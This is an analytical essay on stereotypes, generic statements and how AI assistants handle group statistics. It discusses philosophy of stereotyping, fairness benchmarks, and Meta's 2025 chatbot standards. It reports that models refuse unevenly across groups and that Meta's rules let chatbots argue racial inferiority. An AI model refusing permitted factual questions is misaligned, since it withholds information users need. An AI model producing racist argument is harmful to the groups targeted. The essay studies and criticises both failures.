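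Generalizations about a group may encourage stereotyping even when they contain no insult. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* examined 192 parents talking with their young children. Parents who used more generic statements about gender had children with more essentialist and stereotyped beliefs, even when the statements were neutral or contradicted a stereotype. The statements may not be the cause, since parents who hold such beliefs may also pass them on in other ways.

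Saul questions in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* whether generics deserve special blame. The Zarpie study does not settle this, because it compared generics with sentences about one individual and not with sentences like "Most Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". A rule against all generics would be absurd, since it would forbid "Black Americans face discrimination". But a rule-writer can still treat "Xs are criminals" as a different claim from a statistic about crime among Xs, and require better evidence for it.

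### Is a stereotype wrong if it is accurate?

Philosophers disagree about whether a stereotype has to be false. In a 2004 article, Lawrence Blum defined stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations that people keep despite contrary evidence. He thought stereotyping someone was wrong partly because it meant failing to see that person as an individual and overlooking the variety within the group. Erin Beeghly prefers a neutral definition, in which stereotyping means judging people by the group they belong to. Such judgments may be accurate or even harmless. By her definition, a man who gives up his seat to an old woman because old people tire easily is stereotyping her.

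Blum's definition is closer to how people use the word "stereotype" as a criticism. Beeghly's is more useful for writing a rule, because it doesn't specify what is wrong with a particular stereotype, so the rule-writer has to. If a rule just forbids "stereotypes", a moderator using Blum's definition must decide whether each generalization is false, while one using Beeghly's would have to remove a remark about tired pensioners.

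The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that many stereotypes are largely accurate. He and his colleagues compared people's beliefs about groups with census figures, surveys and other records. For stereotypes about race and sex in the United States, the correlations between beliefs and records were typically above 0.5, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. He accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate, notably those about national character.

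These results are hard to reconcile with the view that stereotypes are mere fantasy. But a high correlation shows mainly that people put groups in roughly the right order, not that they know how large the differences are. Jussim also checks the size of the errors, but he usually counts an estimate within 10 percentage points as accurate, which is too generous for rare behaviour. Someone who thought 11 percent of Xs were convicted last year would pass, although the true figure in the example is 1.2 percent. The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian object that people mostly hold stereotypes as generics, so accurate percentages do not vindicate the stereotypes. Jussim could fairly answer that he tests the beliefs people can state precisely, but then his findings support sentences like rung 1, not "Xs are criminals".

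The records are also flawed, because a conviction rate depends on whom the police stop as well as on who commits crimes. Even when the rates are accurate, they are weak evidence of why the groups differ. Suppose the courts convict 30 in every 1,000 men under 30 and 3 in every 1,000 other people, whether they are Xs or not. If a third of Xs are men under 30, compared with a ninth of other residents, the overall rates are 12 per 1,000 for Xs and 6 per 1,000 for other residents. The statistic at rung 1 is then true, even though being an X makes no difference to anyone's chance of a conviction.

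### Can a true belief wrong someone?

In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at his club in Washington, where nearly all the other Black men present were staff. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. She had some statistical evidence for assuming he was staff, but most people think she wronged him.

Rima Basu thinks that a belief can itself wrong someone, even when it is true and supported by the evidence. In one of her cases, a waiter knows of research showing that Black diners tip less on average, predicts that a Black customer will tip badly, and is right. Basu holds that the customer still has a complaint, because the waiter judged him by his race. Bolinger locates the fault in treating such a belief as settled when deciding what to do. On her view, the woman at the club could think it likely that Franklin was staff, but she should not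 have acted as if she knew, because such mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people and the harm accumulates.

Georgi Gardiner replies that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what is wrong in cases like this. The proportion of Black staff supported only the belief that the man probably worked there, so the woman had too little evidence to conclude that he did. David Enoch and Levi Spectre go further and deny that beliefs can wrong anyone. On their view, the wrong lies in what people do, or in the carelessness that led to the belief.

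Gardiner's reply works well for the club but less well for the waiter, if he believes only that the customer will probably tip badly. If he serves that customer as well as everyone else, it is hard to say what the customer has lost. Bolinger's view is the easiest to apply to speech, because asserting a claim is one way of treating it as settled. But they all discuss judgments about a particular person. Even if Basu is right that the waiter wrongs his customer by applying the average to him, the researcher who published the average has not done that. Her argument is a reason to use a statistic carefully, not to suppress it.

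### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that governed the company's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Slashdot's *Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold 'Sensual' Chats With Kids* (2025). It let chatbots help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people", according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). It prohibited dehumanizing words, such as comparisons with animals.

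Whether a generalization about a group counts as hate speech depends on its wording. A paragraph that claims a race has low intelligence and cites some test scores is allowed, while a cruder version of the same claim is treated as hate speech. Yet the version with test scores is more useful to anyone who wants to persuade people that the race is inferior.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Slashdot, Meta removed the provisions about children, which were the main scandal, and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports less specifically that Meta removed "the concerning portions". Neither account shows that Meta withdrew the passage on race.

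Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) reports that Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate such material. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling content and producing it itself. Meta seems to have been stricter with its users than with its own chatbot, the reverse of what this distinction suggests. Its rule for users forbids "unsupported" comparisons of inherent intelligence between groups, so its chatbot could have written a paragraph that a moderator might then have removed from Facebook.

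Other companies draw the line in different places. The table applies their rules to three claims, and the entries are interpretations.

| Rule | The statistic | "Xs are criminals" | "Xs are less intelligent by nature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, for users | Allowed | Probably forbidden, though immigrants have less protection | Forbidden if "unsupported" |
| Meta, 2025 chatbot standards | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed without dehumanizing words |
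| YouTube | Allowed unless it incites hatred | Forbidden if it incites hatred | Forbidden |
| X | In doubt | Forbidden as a fearful stereotype | Depends on whether it counts as an attack |
| OpenAI, for its models | Allowed | Forbidden as demeaning | Forbidden as demeaning |
| Google, for Gemini | Allowed | No specific clause | Forbidden as a claim of inferiority |
| Anthropic, for customers | Allowed unless misleading | Forbidden if misleading | Forbidden if misleading |

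It is unclear whether X's policy prohibits the statistic in sentence E. The policy has treated it as incitement to claim that members of a protected category are "more likely" to take part in illegal activities, and read literally, that covers the sentence. But the policy's example is about "all" members of a religious group being terrorists, which suggests that X had generics and universal claims in mind.

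### Benchmarks that reward sameness

Researchers test language models for stereotypes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or sentences. A common method is to pair a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that doesn't, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks made of contrasting sentences and found that the designers often had not said clearly what they were measuring or why it was harmful. If a benchmark counts a belief about Norwegians and salmon the same as a belief about Black people and crime, its average score is hard to interpret.

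Many fairness benchmarks also assume that an unbiased model treats all groups identically, including 32 of the 37 reviewed in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025). A model could do well on these benchmarks by denying every difference between groups, including real ones, such as men but not women being liable to conscription under American law.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half had a right answer that distinguished between two groups, and half had one that treated them alike. One question asked which group was overrepresented in a certain occupation in 2020. They gave each of ten models two scores. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where there is a difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 where there is none. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6.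 Its contextual awareness, which falls when a model picks a group when there is no difference, is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at avoiding false differences but no better at recognizing real ones. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognizing real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then reply that neither sex was. The models rarely refused, so their main failure was claiming that groups are the same when they are not. This is arguably worse than refusing, because the user doesn't know anything is missing.

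Four of the eight question sets test values instead of facts. One question is whether it is more harmful to joke that Africans take out loans to buy food or to say the same of Europeans, and the answer scored as correct is Africans. Wang and colleagues cite Matsuda and Lepoutre for the underlying principle. A model that rated both jokes equally harmful would lose marks for disagreeing with a contested premise rather than for getting a fact wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values, and they advise against averaging the eight sets together. The factual sets are better evidence. The tests date from late 2024, and newer models may do better, but greater capability alone did not improve results among the models tested.

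### Who gets a refusal?

*FairI Tales* (2025), a benchmark of Indian stereotypes, measures nearly the opposite. It asks models to choose between two identities, and counts answering "both", answering "neither" or declining to answer as a refusal. It treats a low refusal rate as a sign of poor alignment. Models refused more often in negative scenarios and on stereotype tasks, but seldom refused when the stereotype was religious. "Neither" is a good answer when the question gives no evidence about which person behaved badly, but the benchmark by Wang and colleagues would correctly mark it wrong when census data settle the question.

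Models can also refuse unevenly across groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) swapped the group named in each prompt. Across the models tested, prompts about Mexicans were refused most often of any nationality, and prompts about men were refused least often of any gender. No sexual orientation had a consistently high refusal rate. A user who asks the same question about two groups and is refused for only one may well conclude that the withheld answer is shameful.

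How a researcher words the question also matters. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) asked models how "society" viewed a group and told them that their own beliefs were of no interest. Because this is a question about public opinion, an assistant can report that many people think gay men are effeminate without asserting that they are. When the researchers asked for stories instead, they counted general statements with no specific character as refusals, so a cautious but informative reply could count as a refusal.

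### Answering without climbing the ladder

Refusing rung 1 harms the groups themselves. A lawyer who wants to show that the police stop Xs unfairly needs the figures on Xs, and so does a doctor looking for a neglected disease. If the assistant refuses a user who only wants to know whether a rumour about Xs is true, the user may find the figure on a website that also supplies rungs 2 to 5.

The opposite risk is that an assistant makes a slur sound as authoritative as a statistic, because it writes fluently and seems impartial. It may also move from rung 1 to rung 2 by accident when it summarises research, because scientists do so too. TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* describes a study of 1,149 psychology papers, 79 percent of which stated at least one result as a generic. Replacing the generic need not make the answer less convincing. *Generics in science communication*, a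 2026 study of laypeople, scientists and language models, found that participants overall rated conclusions in the past tense as more credible and less sweeping than generics.

On balance, the assistant should answer the factual question. For the invented Xs, a good answer gives both rates, adds that 988 in 1,000 Xs had no conviction, and explains that the difference disappears when people of the same age and sex are compared. Giving only the rates, 12 against 6, would be accurate but misleading, and saying there is no difference would be false. If researchers don't know what causes a real difference, the assistant should say so rather than guess at a reassuring explanation.

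The case for refusing is much stronger when the user wants the assistant to argue for rung 3 or 4 in its own words, as Meta's standards allowed. The assistant can still explain the claim without writing propaganda for it. If a user asks for the conviction rates and then for a leaflet headed "Xs are criminals", the assistant can provide the rates but decline to write the leaflet, since the rates do not support the heading.
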